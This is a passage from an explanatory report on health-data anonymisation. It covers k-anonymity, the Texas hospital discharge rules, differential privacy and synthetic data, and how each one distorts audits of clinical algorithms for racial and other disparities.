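k-anonymity also has gaps. An attacker who knows that the hospital blanks only rare races can guess that Tate isn't White. Attribute inference also remains possible when everyone in a group shares a diagnosis. Among patients who had died by suicide, Simon and colleagues found that in about 18% of the groups of three to five records, every patient had a diagnosis of depression.

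The protection also depends on the hospital choosing the right quasi-identifiers. *Anonymization*, a review of such methods, warns that the protection can fail if an attacker knows even one more fact about a patient. It also notes that two k-anonymous files made from the same records may not be k-anonymous when combined. This problem could arise if a hospital releases one file with exact ages for one auditor and another with small areas for a second. HHS lets an expert approve a separate file for each purpose, but the expert must first make sure that nobody could combine the files to identify a patient.

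### When the rare records matter most

Simon and colleagues tested whether a few records could be deleted harmlessly from a file of 2.96 million used to build models that predict suicidal behaviour. They listed the facts that an attacker could find in a state's death records: age group, sex, race, Hispanic ethnicity, state, year and death by suicide. The combination of these facts was unique for 583 records.

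Age, sex and race are all strongly related to suicide risk, so the researchers first tried removing the state and the year instead. Only 21 records were then unique, and 37, including those 21, were in groups of one or two. The researchers give the second figure as 58, apparently because they counted the unique records twice. The hospitals could have deleted all 37 records and kept more than 99.99% of the file.

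But the records came disproportionately from adolescents and smaller racial and ethnic groups. Deleting them would have removed eight of the 16 suicide deaths among patients aged 13 to 17, and researchers studying teenagers need those records most. Simon and colleagues therefore advise against publishing the data on suicide deaths openly. They recommend a data use agreement or a system in which researchers submit analyses without receiving the records.

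The same procedure affected a much smaller share of suicide attempts, which are more common. Among adolescents, the rare records contained only nine of 1,275 attempts, and the researchers thought that open publication might be reasonable once the hospitals had deleted or altered those records. The number of deleted records was similar in both cases, so a hospital can't judge the loss from that number alone and has to check which patients and outcomes it is losing.

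### The Texas hospital discharge rules

Texas publishes records of hospital stays under state law, about 3.4 million of them for 2025. The state applies fixed minimum counts rather than commissioning an expert's analysis for each release. Xu and Zhang list the rules as they stood in 2019. The table compares the main ones with those in the *Texas Hospital Inpatient Discharge Public Use Data File (PUDF) User Manual* (2025), which the Texas Department of State Health Services (DSHS) last updated in August 2026.

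| If a record meets this condition | Rule in 2019 | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital has fewer than 10 patients of that race | Remove race and ethnicity | Change race to "Other" and remove ethnicity |
| The diagnoses include HIV or a substance use disorder | Remove sex and ZIP code, widen the age band | The same, and remove the county |
| The diagnoses include a mental health disorder | None listed | Remove sex, ZIP code and county |
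| The hospital has fewer than 5 patients of that sex | Remove ZIP code and hospital | The same |
| The hospital has fewer than 50 patients | Remove ZIP code and hospital | The same |
| The ZIP code has fewer than 30 patients | Remove its last two digits | The same |

The change to "Other" may not be new, since Xu and Zhang only summarise the 2019 rule, but it makes the loss harder to see. An auditor can see that data is missing from a blank field, but "Other" also covers patients whose hospital reported that category. The main clue that the state changed a patient's recorded race is the blank ethnicity field, which an auditor who looks only at race would miss.

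The rule counts patients hospital by hospital, so it can suppress the race of a group that is large across the state. Suppose 40 hospitals each treat eight American Indian patients. Each hospital is below the minimum of 10, so the rule suppresses the race of all 320 patients. If one hospital had treated all 320, the file would show their race. Texas releases the file by quarter. If it also counts patients by quarter, a hospital that treats nine American Indian patients each quarter would have the race of all 36 suppressed for the year.

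Texas treats sex differently from race. When a hospital has fewer than five patients of one sex, the state keeps their sex in the file but removes the hospital and ZIP code. If it did the same for race, the file would still show 320 American Indian patients, though an auditor could not tell which hospitals had treated them. This change would help statewide audits but hinder audits of a single hospital.

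The diagnosis rules mask sex and location. A researcher who tested a public risk formula on psychiatric patients could therefore compare racial groups, subject to the minimum of 10, but not men with women or one county with another. Researchers can apply for a separate file with Texas DSHS's *Texas Hospital Inpatient Research Data File* (2025), a request form that goes to an ethics board and a steering committee. But Texas DSHS states that federal confidentiality rules require it to mask sex and location for protected diagnoses in research files too.

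The state applies all these rules even though users of the public file must sign a contract that forbids them to identify patients. Anyone who knowingly or negligently releases data in breach of the contract commits a crime and can be fined up to $10,000.

### Minimum cell sizes in published tables

Researchers with full access to patient records may still face limits on what they can publish. HHS notes that various state and federal agencies set minimum counts for summary tables. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, bars researchers from publishing any count of 1 to 10 patients from its data, or any percentage or total from which a reader could work out such a count. If a table gives a total of 160 patients and the visible groups add up to 152, a reader can tell that the hidden group has eight, so the researcher must hide a second number.

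The minimum of 11 corresponds to the 9% risk limit, since 1/11 is about 9%. The UC Davis audit reported that the algorithm had flagged six of the eight American Indian or Alaska Native patients who had an emergency visit. An auditor who found the same numbers in Medicare data could not publish them, because both are below 11, but could merge the group with others or add years of data until the counts were large enough.

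### Brown's impossibility result

Brown's doctoral dissertation, *Identifying and Addressing Constraints to Fair De-identification and Data Sharing* (2024), proves that in most real-world settings a file of de-identified individual records cannot give all patients both the same privacy risk and the same loss of detail.

Suppose, for example, that a file covers 1,000 White and 20 American Indian patients who became ill. Both groups are spread evenly between the ages of 40 and 79, and no two American Indian patients are the same age. An attacker knows each patient's age and race.

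| How the hospital publishes ages | Risk for White patients | Risk for American Indian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Single years for everyone | 4% (1 in 25) | 100% |
| Ten-year bands for everyone | 0.4% (1 in 250) | 20% (1 in 5) |
| Different bands for each group, to equalise the risk | 20%, with bands of about ten weeks | 20%, with ten-year bands |

In the first two rows, all patients' records keep the same detail, but the risks differ widely. In the last row, the risks are equal, but an auditor would know White patients' ages to within weeks and American Indian patients' ages only to within a decade. The hospital could delete race and put everyone in one pool, but then nobody could compare the groups.

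The conflict arises because the groups differ. Brown, Clayton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robin Hood* that each group has its own trade-off between privacy and usefulness. In the example, two groups of 1,000 with the same spread of ages would have equal risk whichever age bands the hospital chose, but real patient groups are rarely so alike. Snoke, a statistician at the research organisation RAND, similarly argued in a 2023 talk on privacy and equity that no method is inherently fair, and that smaller and more varied groups are fundamentally harder to protect. Snoke recommends measuring the trade-off separately for each group.

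Brown's result rules out perfect equality between patients, which HIPAA does not require. A hospital can comply with the law if every patient's risk is very small, even if some risks are smaller than others, and an audit can succeed if each group keeps enough detail, even if one keeps more. The result therefore leaves open the possibility of a file that is safe enough and detailed enough for a particular audit.

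### Robin Hood

Brown and colleagues add that standard methods worsen the differences between groups because they are deterministic, always changing the same value in the same way. Their alternative, Robin Hood, randomly alters the majority's records in a way that protects the minority's privacy, so the minority's records can keep more detail.

The following scheme is simpler than the published algorithm but illustrates the principle. In the example above, the hospital needed ten-year age bands to put five American Indian patients in each group. Suppose it instead uses five-year bands, which hold two or three American Indian patients each. It then picks 20 of the 1,000 White patients at random within the bands and changes their race to "American Indian", so that each band has five records with that label. The risk for American Indian patients is still 20%, and the file now gives their ages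 twice as precisely, but 2% of White patients' records list the wrong race.

An auditor can correct for the false labels. Suppose the algorithm missed 50% of the American Indian patients and 25% of the White patients. Among the 40 records labelled American Indian, it missed 10 of the 20 correctly labelled patients and, on average, five of the 20 mislabelled White patients, for a combined rate of 37.5%. If the hospital discloses that half of the labels are false, the auditor can solve ½x + ½ × 25% = 37.5% to recover the true rate for American Indian patients, x = 50%. But this estimate is less certain than one from accurate labels. Its standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves an estimate, is about 15 percentage points instead of about 11.

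Brown and colleagues tested Robin Hood on simulated data and real census data. It gave all records equal privacy protection on average over the random changes, though the risks could still differ between records in any one published file. Its estimates of disparities were more accurate and more consistent than those from standard k-anonymity methods. Neither test used hospital records, which have many more fields that could single out a patient.

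HIPAA would not stop a hospital from trying the method. HHS does not prescribe how an expert should reduce risk, and its guidance lists perturbation, which replaces true values with equally specific false ones, as one option. The expert would have to show that the risk in the altered file was very small, and the hospital would have to tell auditors how many labels it had changed.

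## Differential privacy and synthetic data

Robin Hood changes the labels on individual records, and its protection depends on which facts an attacker knows. Differential privacy also relies on randomness, but its guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, because it limits how much one person's data can affect what a hospital releases. Hospitals can use it when they publish statistics, train algorithms or make synthetic records.

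### The definition of differential privacy

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's entry, and a procedure M that computes a result with some randomness. According to *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a review of 74 studies, M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O]

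Under differential privacy, changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where ε is the privacy budget. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Ruth Ellison's record is in a dataset. The table shows how sure the attacker could become after seeing a published result.

| ε | e^ε | Attacker's certainty afterwards, at most |
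|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

These are worst cases, and real attacks usually fall well short of them. But researchers often train medical algorithms with ε near 8, where the mathematical guarantee alone rules out very little. Private training usually relies on a slightly weaker definition, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side. Researchers often set δ to about one divided by the number of records.

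HIPAA sets no value for ε. An expert who relied on differential privacy would have to explain why the chosen value made the risk of identification "very small".

### Noise in a small group's missed-case rate

A common way to publish a count privately is the Laplace mechanism, which adds random noise to the true number. The noise is drawn from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and peaks at zero. Its scale is the count's sensitivity, meaning the most that one person's data can change the count, divided by ε. A count has a sensitivity of 1, so the standard deviation of the noise is √2/ε.

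This is enough noise because the probability of adding x to the count is proportional to e^(−ε|x|). If the true count were 13 instead of 12, its distance from any number the hospital might publish would change by at most 1, so the probability of publishing that number would change by a factor of at most e^ε.

Suppose a hospital's algorithm missed 200 of the 2,000 White patients who became ill and 12 of the 60 Native American patients who did. The hospital publishes the totals of 2,000 and 60 exactly and adds noise to the two counts of missed patients. The differential privacy guarantee then covers whether the algorithm missed a given patient, but not whether that patient is in the data.

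| | White patients | Native American patients |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Ordinary sampling error | 0.7 points | 5 points |
| Noise at ε = 1 | 0.07 points | 2.4 points |
| Noise at ε = 0.1 | 0.7 points | 24 points |

The hospital adds the same noise to both counts, typically 1.4 patients at ε = 1 and 14 patients at ε = 0.1. Fourteen patients are less than 1% of 2,000 but almost a quarter of 60. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) makes the general point that the noise needed to protect one person distorts results more for a subgroup because it has fewer people.

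At ε = 1, the noise barely affects the audit. Chance alone would typically move a rate based on 60 patients by about 5.2 points, and the noise raises this to about 5.7. At ε = 0.1, the result is almost useless. The published figures would have a 27% chance of showing that the algorithm misses a smaller share of Native American patients than of White patients, and a 15% chance of showing a negative count of missed Native American patients.

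Noise shrinks faster than sampling error as a group grows. If the true rate is 20% and ε is 0.1, noise exceeds sampling error in groups of fewer than 1,250 patients. At ε = 1, it does so only in groups of 12 or fewer.

An auditor who knows ε can widen the confidence interval to account for the noise. This is harder with the deletions Xu and Zhang describe, because the auditor does not know the missing values. Noise can also replace a minimum cell size. Instead of hiding a count of eight, a hospital using ε = 1 could publish a number that is typically off by one or two.

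Privacy budgets add up when a hospital publishes several results about the same people. The two counts in the table can each use the full budget, because each patient belongs to only one of the groups. But an auditor might also want false alarms, calibration at several scores, and results by year. If the hospital splits a total budget of 1 equally over ten such counts for each group, each count gets 0.1, and the noise in the Native American rate rises from 2.4 points to 24. The auditor therefore has to choose the most important questions before seeing any answers.

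### Training an algorithm privately

Noise in a published count makes an audit less precise. Training an algorithm with differential privacy changes the algorithm itself, so auditors then have to check whether the change harmed some groups more than others.

In ordinary training, a computer takes a batch of records and calculates a gradient for each one, which is the adjustment to the model that would reduce its error on that record. The computer applies the average gradient and repeats this with another batch. The usual private method, DP-SGD, also shortens, or clips, any gradient longer than a fixed limit, so that no record can change the model too much, and adds noise to the average. Software tracks the privacy budget used over all the rounds.

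Once training ends, running the model uses no more of the privacy budget, because its predictions do not draw on the training records again. An auditor could therefore test it any number of times. But the test would need other patients' records, including their race and outcomes, and private training does not protect those patients. To publish the resulting error rates with differential privacy, the hospital would have to add noise to them as well.

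Clipping can affect small groups more than large ones. *SoftAdaClip* (Soleymani, Dadsetan and Rudzicz, 2025) explains that underrepresented groups often have longer gradients because the model finds their patterns harder to learn. If the clipping limit is 1, a gradient of length 0.5 is unchanged, but one of length 4 loses three-quarters of its length, so the model learns less from the patients it already fits badly.

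The researchers replaced the fixed limit with a function that shortens gradients more smoothly. They tested it at ε = 8 on two sets of intensive care records and one set of income data. In the best result across these tests, it reduced performance gaps between groups by 87% compared with standard DP-SGD, so that figure is not a typical improvement for health data.

### What private training does to each group

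In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) trained algorithms to find heart and lung problems in 193,311 chest x-rays from a German hospital. The table shows the AUROC for some of the groups they compared.

| Patients | No privacy | ε = 7.89 | ε = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.897 | 0.874 | 0.831 |
| Men | 0.895 | 0.871 | 0.827 |
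| Women | 0.901 | 0.877 | 0.839 |
| Under 30 | 0.916 | 0.897 | 0.865 |
| 80 and over | 0.882 | 0.855 | 0.813 |

The researchers concluded that private training largely did not increase discrimination by age or sex. The results at ε = 7.89 support that conclusion, but at ε = 0.29 the gap between the youngest and oldest patients grew from about 0.03 to 0.05.

Patients under 30 were the smallest age group, with 1,165 of the 39,809 test images, but accuracy fell least for them. The researchers suggest that younger patients' x-rays are easier to read. Among diagnoses, accuracy also fell most for those the algorithm already predicted poorly, and the loss had almost no relation to the number of examples. A small group therefore does not necessarily lose the most accuracy from private training, although it may if its cases are also hard to diagnose.

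A much larger experiment found that the effect depends heavily on what the model learned before private training. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) used 591,884 chest x-rays from five datasets. It compared models with different earlier training, each then trained with ε of at most 1. The table shows average AUROC over the five datasets for four of these starting models. The age gap is the difference between the best and worst of three age bands, and the worst group is the lowest-scoring of these bands and the two sexes.

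| Earlier training | All patients, no privacy | All patients, ε ≤ 1 | Worst group, ε ≤ 1 | Age gap, ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other chest x-rays | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.782 | 0.044 |
| Other chest x-rays, with differential privacy | 0.844 | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.072 |
| Labelled everyday images | 0.846 | 0.668 | 0.613 | 0.062 |
| None | 0.639 | 0.521 | 0.498 | 0.036 |

The model with no earlier training had the smallest age gap, but only because it performed little better than chance for every age group. An audit that reported only the gap would rank it the fairest of the four. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the accuracy of the worst group alongside the gap.

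Earlier training on chest x-rays worked best, but those x-rays also came from patients. When the researchers protected these patients too, the worst group's AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.697, and the age gap was the widest in the table. The privacy guarantee covers each x-ray separately, so it is weaker for a patient who has several.

Neither experiment tested race, and the 2026 study could not, because the dataset lists it used do not record race or ethnicity. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the review cited above, found that only five of its 74 studies explicitly examined fairness under differential privacy. Four of those compared only age and sex, and the fifth also compared race, in chest CT scans. There is therefore very little direct evidence on whether private training harms racial minorities in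 medicine.

Research outside medicine has not settled the question either. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) found that the answer can depend on the measure. In one dataset, private training widened the accuracy gap between groups but not the AUROC gap, and in another it widened only the AUROC gap.

Private training can also change which facts a model relies on. *Privacy-aware adversarial defense with explainable AI for adversarial robustness in AI model* found that, in tests on MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database, private training made a model give more weight to patients' ethnicity and insurance type. An auditor who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this change, though it does not prove that the model made more errors for any group.

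Hospitals with few patients may not be able to reach a useful ε. *HIV-PrivFed*, a study of models that predict HIV risk in several cities, lists an ε of 10 or less as a goal for future work. The ε it achieved fell steeply as the number of patients in each city grew.

### How synthetic records are made

A hospital can also release synthetic data, which are artificial records drawn from a statistical model of the real ones. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that do this in two stages. The program first chooses which fields to link and measures how they vary together in the real data. It then uses those measurements to generate artificial records. For example, it might draw a patient's race, then illness at the rate for that race, and then a high or low score at the rate for that illness.

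This program would erase the disparity in the example above. It links the score to illness but not to race, so the synthetic algorithm would miss patients in both groups at the overall rate of 212 in 2,060, or about 10%. An auditor would see no gap, although the real algorithm missed Native American patients twice as often.

A program that also linked the score to race could preserve the gap, but it would have to estimate the Native American rate from 60 people. Generating 6,000 synthetic Native American patients would not make that estimate more reliable, because all of them would be based on the same 60 people. A confidence interval calculated as if the 6,000 were real patients would be much too narrow.

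Andrey and colleagues suggest fitting a separate model to each group. This keeps every link between race and the other fields, but a small group's model has very few records to learn from. They tested the idea on artificial and socio-demographic data, not health records.

Some synthetic data generators deliberately change the balance between groups. Andrey and colleagues note that most research on fair synthetic data treats the real data as biased and tries to correct them. *FairTabGen* (2025), for example, describes a generator for MIMIC-IV records whose output cut the majority racial group by 30.27% and raised the minority group by 30.75%. Such data may help a developer train a fairer algorithm, but an auditor can't use them to measure the original disparity. An auditor needs synthetic health records that preserve the real patterns within each subgroup, which is the standard in *MedEqualizer*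 (2025).

### Why synthetic records are not private by default

Gallon (2024), in *Synthetic Data and Health Equity*, describes synthetic data as free of personally identifiable or sensitive information. This common view is reasonable for some kinds of synthetic data. Gallon's example is Synthea, a program that used algorithms and rules to simulate the residents of Massachusetts. Patients invented from general rules reveal little about any real person, but researchers cannot use them to find a disparity that the rules leave out.

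The risk that synthetic data will reveal a real patient's information is greater when the program generating it learns from only one hospital's records. If only one patient has a particular combination of age, race and diagnoses, a flexible program may reproduce that combination almost exactly. Removing names beforehand would not prevent this. Synthetic data may also be open to membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a particular person's record was in the original data.

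Andrey and colleagues report that most leading methods for making synthetic data use differential privacy. These methods add noise to measurements of the real records, then generate artificial patients from the noisy measurements. The artificial patients have the same privacy guarantee as the measurements, and generating more of them doesn't increase the privacy loss.

This noise creates the same problem for small groups as noise in a published table. In the separate-model method, Andrey and colleagues use 1% of the privacy budget to measure the size of each group. With a total ε of 1, the noise in each group's size has a standard deviation of about 141 people. That hardly matters for a group of 100,000, but a group of 60 could vanish from the synthetic data or appear several times too large.

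HIPAA has no separate de-identification method for synthetic data. A hospital that wants to publish synthetic records modelled on its own patients would be wise to have an expert assess the risk, especially if the program that generates them gives no formal privacy guarantee.

### The synthetic copy of the 2019 data

Obermeyer and colleagues used the R package synthpop to make the synthetic copy of their care-management data. They released the copy with all the code for their analyses. It may be safe, but they did not report a formal privacy guarantee or a value of ε, so there is no published mathematical limit on what the copy could reveal.

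Other researchers can run the code on the synthetic copy, check how it defines groups and counts illnesses, and look for mistakes. They can also use the copy to develop new ways to audit an algorithm, as Modenesi and colleagues did. But they cannot check whether the hospital's records were accurate or whether the published figures follow from the real data.

A disparity measured only in the synthetic copy might come from the program that made it. Modenesi and colleagues found a gap between women and men in the synthetic copy. The hospital's real patients may show the same gap, or synthpop may have distorted the links between sex, cost and illness. Someone with access to the real records would have to repeat the comparison to find out. A real disparity may also be missing from the copy.

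The racial disparity has much stronger support, because it came from real records and the manufacturer confirmed it in its own.

### Tests of synthetic data on small groups

*Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether synthetic patients can show how well an algorithm works for small groups. It uses two databases of intensive care patients: MIMIC-III, an earlier version of MIMIC-IV, with 38,129 patients, and eICU, with 113,380. It divides the patients into 32 groups by age, sex and ethnicity.

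The researchers trained a synthetic data generator on 45% of the patients and trained algorithms to predict death and long stays on another 45%. Within the generator's share of the data, they used a random 80% of each group to calculate a reference AUROC and the other 20% to represent the small sample an auditor might have. They then checked whether the small real sample or a larger set of synthetic patients gave an AUROC closer to the reference.

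| Prediction | Database | Average error, small real sample | Average error, synthetic patients | Groups where synthetic patients were closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | MIMIC-III | 0.142 | 0.081 | 84% |
| Death | eICU | 0.075 | 0.050 | 76% |
| Stay over three days | MIMIC-III | 0.067 | 0.042 | 76% |
| Stay over three days | eICU | 0.044 | 0.028 | 72% |

The table gives results for the best generator, which the researchers had adjusted for this purpose. Two others beat the small samples in 44% to 72% of groups, depending on the generator, database and prediction.

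The generator had an advantage because it learned from all the real patients in each group, including those who provided the reference, while the small sample had only a fifth of each group. The test therefore resembles a hospital that has many records and gives an outside auditor a synthetic version, which may be more useful than a small real sample. But the test does not show that synthetic patients can make up for real patients whom the hospital never treated.

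The remaining errors are also large compared with the gaps that auditors look for. The average error of 0.081 for deaths in MIMIC-III is about twice the AUROC gap between English speakers and other patients in the SOFA-2 audit. In 16% to 28% of groups, the synthetic patients were no closer to the reference than the small sample was, and an auditor without the real records could not tell which groups these were.

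Ibrahim and colleagues measured only AUROC, which depends on how an algorithm ranks patients. Synthetic data could preserve the ranking but lower one group's scores, so that more of its sick patients fell below the cut-off for extra care. This would raise the missed-case rate without changing the AUROC. An auditor who needs missed-case rates would want a separate test of whether the synthetic data preserve them.

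*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) found that synthetic data were better than real data only for groups with few real images. It measured errors in the Matthews correlation coefficient, a score for a classifier's accuracy that runs from −1 to 1.

| Real test images in the group | Average error, real images | Average error, synthetic images |
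|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,500 | 0.183 | 0.081 |
| 1,500 or more | 0.070 | 0.178 |

The synthetic images ranked all seven groups correctly by accuracy, so the study suggests using synthetic images to decide which groups need attention. To estimate how large the problem is, it recommends whichever source has the smaller error for a group of that size, which means real images once there are enough of them.

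The generator in the intensive care experiment had no formal privacy guarantee, and Ibrahim and colleagues call for differential privacy and privacy audits before anyone uses it with sensitive records. Adding differential privacy could remove much of the generator's benefit for small groups. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) summarises earlier research in which differentially private synthetic data could maintain overall accuracy but often worsened fairness for minority groups.

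## How anonymised data change measured disparities

An auditor who works from anonymised records may miss a disparity that the hospital's own records show, or find one that those records do not support. Xu and Zhang predicted which error each kind of anonymisation would cause, then tested their predictions on hospital records. They distinguish methods that remove data, such as by deleting rare records or replacing values with an average, from methods that add random noise, such as differential privacy.

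### Testing for a gap and measuring its size

A researcher can test whether a gap is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, or measure how large it is. US courts do both. In employment discrimination cases, they commonly look for a gap that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. In cases about harm from drugs or chemicals, they have long asked whether the odds of harm at least doubled. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's.

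The two approaches can give conflicting results. In one of Xu and Zhang's examples, two groups of 10 people have rates of 30% and 70%. The odds ratio is 5.4, but the gap is not statistically significant, because chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. With 500 people in each group, the gap between rates of 45% and 55% is clearly significant, but the odds ratio is only 1.5.

An anonymisation method can make a gap gain or lose statistical significance without changing its measured size, the odds ratio. This happens when the method changes only the standard error, the typical size of a chance error, which affects significance but not the odds ratio.

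### Averaged outcomes and false alarms

One way to make records less distinctive is to sort patients into groups of k and replace each patient's outcome with the group's average. Xu and Zhang prove that this divides the standard error by √k if everyone in a group has the same race and the same values for the other factors in the analysis.

Suppose a hospital has illness scores for 50 Black and 50 White patients. The averages differ by 0.3 points, and scores within each racial group have a standard deviation of 1. The hospital then averages the scores in groups of five. A gap counts as significant if it is more than about twice its standard error.

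| Analysis | Gap | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.3 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| Averaged scores, counted as 100 patients | 0.3 | 0.09 | 3.4 |
| Averaged scores, counted as 20 groups | 0.3 | 0.20 | 1.5 |

The average of five scores varies less than a single score, by a factor of √5. The file repeats each average five times, so software that treats the records as 100 separate patients understates the error. The true uncertainty has not changed, because the gap is the same number calculated from the same patients. An auditor who knows which records share an average can calculate the error correctly by counting groups instead of records.

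If an auditor doesn't correct for this and there is no real gap, a test with a 5% threshold will wrongly find one about 17% of the time when k is 2 and 38% when k is 5.

Hospitals more often coarsen ages and places than outcomes, so this problem probably affects few medical files, but it does arise elsewhere. *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes how the home-rental company Airbnb checks whether guests' booking success differs by perceived race. Airbnb averages the outcomes themselves. The example below, with k = 2, shows this and what happens when Airbnb has to delete a record.

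| Guest | Booking requests before anonymisation | Booking requests after anonymisation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 accepted, 1 rejected | 1 accepted, 1.5 rejected |
| B | 1 accepted, 2 rejected | 1 accepted, 1.5 rejected |
| C | 2 accepted, 1 rejected | No change |
| D | 2 accepted, 1 rejected | No change |
| E | 11 accepted, 1 rejected | Record deleted |

### Deleted records and shifted rates

Airbnb's method deletes guest E's record because nobody else in the table resembles that guest. The overall acceptance rate then falls from 74% (17 of 23) to 55% (6 of 11). If most guests with many bookings belonged to one racial group, deleting their records would lower that group's rate without changing the other groups' rates.

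One of Airbnb's quality scores is the correlation between original and anonymised values. In this example, it is 1.00 for acceptances because the calculation leaves out deleted records. Bloomston and colleagues supplement such scores with a measure for the whole dataset.

Deletion does the most damage when a few people have very large values, as with hospital costs or lengths of stay. In an example from Xu and Zhang, deleting the 10 most unusual of 100 records lowers the average by about 25%, so an average stay of five days would appear to be about 3.7 days. They report a fall of 45%, but their formula gives 31% with natural logarithms, which its proof requires. The 31% is also too high, because the formula divides the remaining total by the original 100 records instead of the 90 that remain.

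A fall of that size in one group but not another could create a gap, hide one or reverse its direction. The result depends on whose records are unusual, so an auditor can't predict it from the anonymisation method alone.

### Noise and hidden gaps

Noise makes results vary more, so a real gap is harder to distinguish from chance. Xu and Zhang therefore expect noise to hide statistically significant gaps but rarely to create them. They also expect it to make gaps look too large as often as too small.

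They also prove an upper limit on statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real gap:

Power ≤ 1 − (1 − α) × e^(−6εn|β|/σ) + 4nδ|β|/σ

Here α is the significance threshold, n is the number of records, β is the gap, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome within a group, and ε and δ are the privacy settings.

In Xu and Zhang's example, a test on 100 original records would detect the gap 80% of the time. With δ close to zero, their proof limits the detection rate after noise is added to 35% at ε = 0.001, where they print 32%. The limit rises to 98% at ε = 0.01 and 100% at ε = 1, where it rules out nothing. It is below the original 80% only when ε is less than about 0.004, and researchers rarely use values that small. The proof therefore gives almost no evidence that noise hides gaps at the settings Xu and Zhang tested, so that claim depends on their experiment.

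### The test on 486,924 hospital records

Xu and Zhang obtained records of 486,924 patients from 244 facilities in one of the five most populous US states, covering a single quarter. They looked for gaps by sex, race, ethnicity and age in two outcomes, admission severity and non-response to treatment. Admission severity is scored from 0 to 4 by a proprietary algorithm that predicts death in hospital. Non-response to treatment means that a patient's predicted risk of death was higher midway through the stay than on admission.

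They analysed the original records, adjusting for insurance, cancer history and length of stay. Then they repeated the analysis after applying the Texas rules for hospital records, k-anonymity with k = 2 and k = 5, and differential privacy with ε between 0.1 and 1. They ran each differentially private analysis 100 times because its noise is random.

| Method | Original records | After anonymisation |
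|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | Odds ratio of 2.79 for non-response among Asian patients | 1.52 |
| k = 2 | No significant gap in severity for Asian patients | Significant gap |
| k = 5 | No significant gap in severity for Hispanic patients | Significantly higher severity |
| Texas rules | No significant gap in severity for Hispanic patients | Significantly lower severity |
| Texas rules | Some non-responders recorded as American Indian | Race removed for all of them |
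| ε = 1 | One significant gap in non-response | Missed in 99% of runs |

After anonymisation, the odds of non-response for Asian patients fell from well above double to less than double, so a court using the doubling rule would have reached the opposite conclusion. For Hispanic patients, an auditor would have found higher or lower severity depending on which anonymisation method the publisher used.

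The non-response results are based on few patients. Of all the records, 21,187 (4.3%) included this outcome, and 1,043 of those patients were non-responders. Asian patients made up 0.5% of the whole file. If their share was the same among the 21,187, there were about 100 of them, and perhaps a dozen did not respond. Blanking a few values could then account for much of the fall from 2.79 to 1.52. By the same reasoning, the Texas rules may have removed the race of only about three American Indian non-responders.

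Admission severity is a stronger test because nearly every record has it. But a "false alarm" here means a gap that is significant in the anonymised file and not in the original, so some false alarms could be small real gaps that the original analysis missed. The 1/√k result does not explain these false alarms, because the k-anonymity software deleted values and did not average outcomes. A more likely cause is that the deletions changed which patients the analysis counted in each group.

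Larger samples did not solve the problem. When Xu and Zhang increased the sample from 10% to 90% of the records, the odds ratios after data removal moved closer to the original ones, but the significance statistics moved further away.

The 99% figure applies to one algorithm, which adds noise while it fits a regression with many variables. The algorithm also includes a penalty that pulls every estimated gap towards zero, which probably hid some of the gap too. An auditor who asked for two noisy counts at ε = 1 might measure the gap much more accurately.

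In *Privacy in Health Disparity Research*, Xu and Zhang (2019) found that including race in public health data can leave some groups more exposed than others. *Presentation on “Privacy Disparity” @ Data & Society* (2019), their summary of that work, reports that both standard anonymisation tools and differential privacy could hide disparities visible in the original data. They conclude that researchers inevitably need more private information about minorities to identify disparities reliably.

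### Swapping and noise in census data

Auditors can rarely choose between noisy data and perfect data, so a fair test of noise compares it with whatever the publisher would otherwise do. For its 2010 census, the US Census Bureau mainly used swapping, which exchanges some details between households in different places. It moved to differential privacy, which adds random noise, for 2020 after its researchers reconstructed records from the 2010 tables and found that 46% of the reconstructed records exactly matched the originals. Critics objected that noise would distort the figures for minorities. Some of their studies treated the published 2010 data as accurate, although swapping had already altered them.

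In *Differential Privacy and Swapping*, Christ, Radway and Bellovin (2022) compared the two methods on artificial census records whose true values they knew. They proved that random swapping moves each neighbourhood's published figures towards the average of the wider population. If a neighbourhood is 40% Asian, the state is 5% Asian and the Census Bureau swaps 20% of records, the neighbourhood's published Asian share will average 33%. The error is larger in neighbourhoods that differ more from the state. Swapping unusual people first, as the bureau did, concentrates the changes on minorities.

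The records covered neighbourhoods of 600 to 1,500 people in nine counties. Differential privacy with ε between 2 and 10 was about as accurate for minorities as swapping, or more accurate, when swap rates were high enough to give acceptable privacy. Swapping also protected minorities less. In a diverse neighbourhood in Alameda County, California, an attacker who matched the swapped records to a public list was nearly five times as likely to identify someone from a minority group as a resident in general.

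The attack needs individual records, but the differentially private version consisted of counts, so Christ and colleagues could not measure that version's risk in the same way. They do not establish which swap rate gives the same privacy as a given ε.

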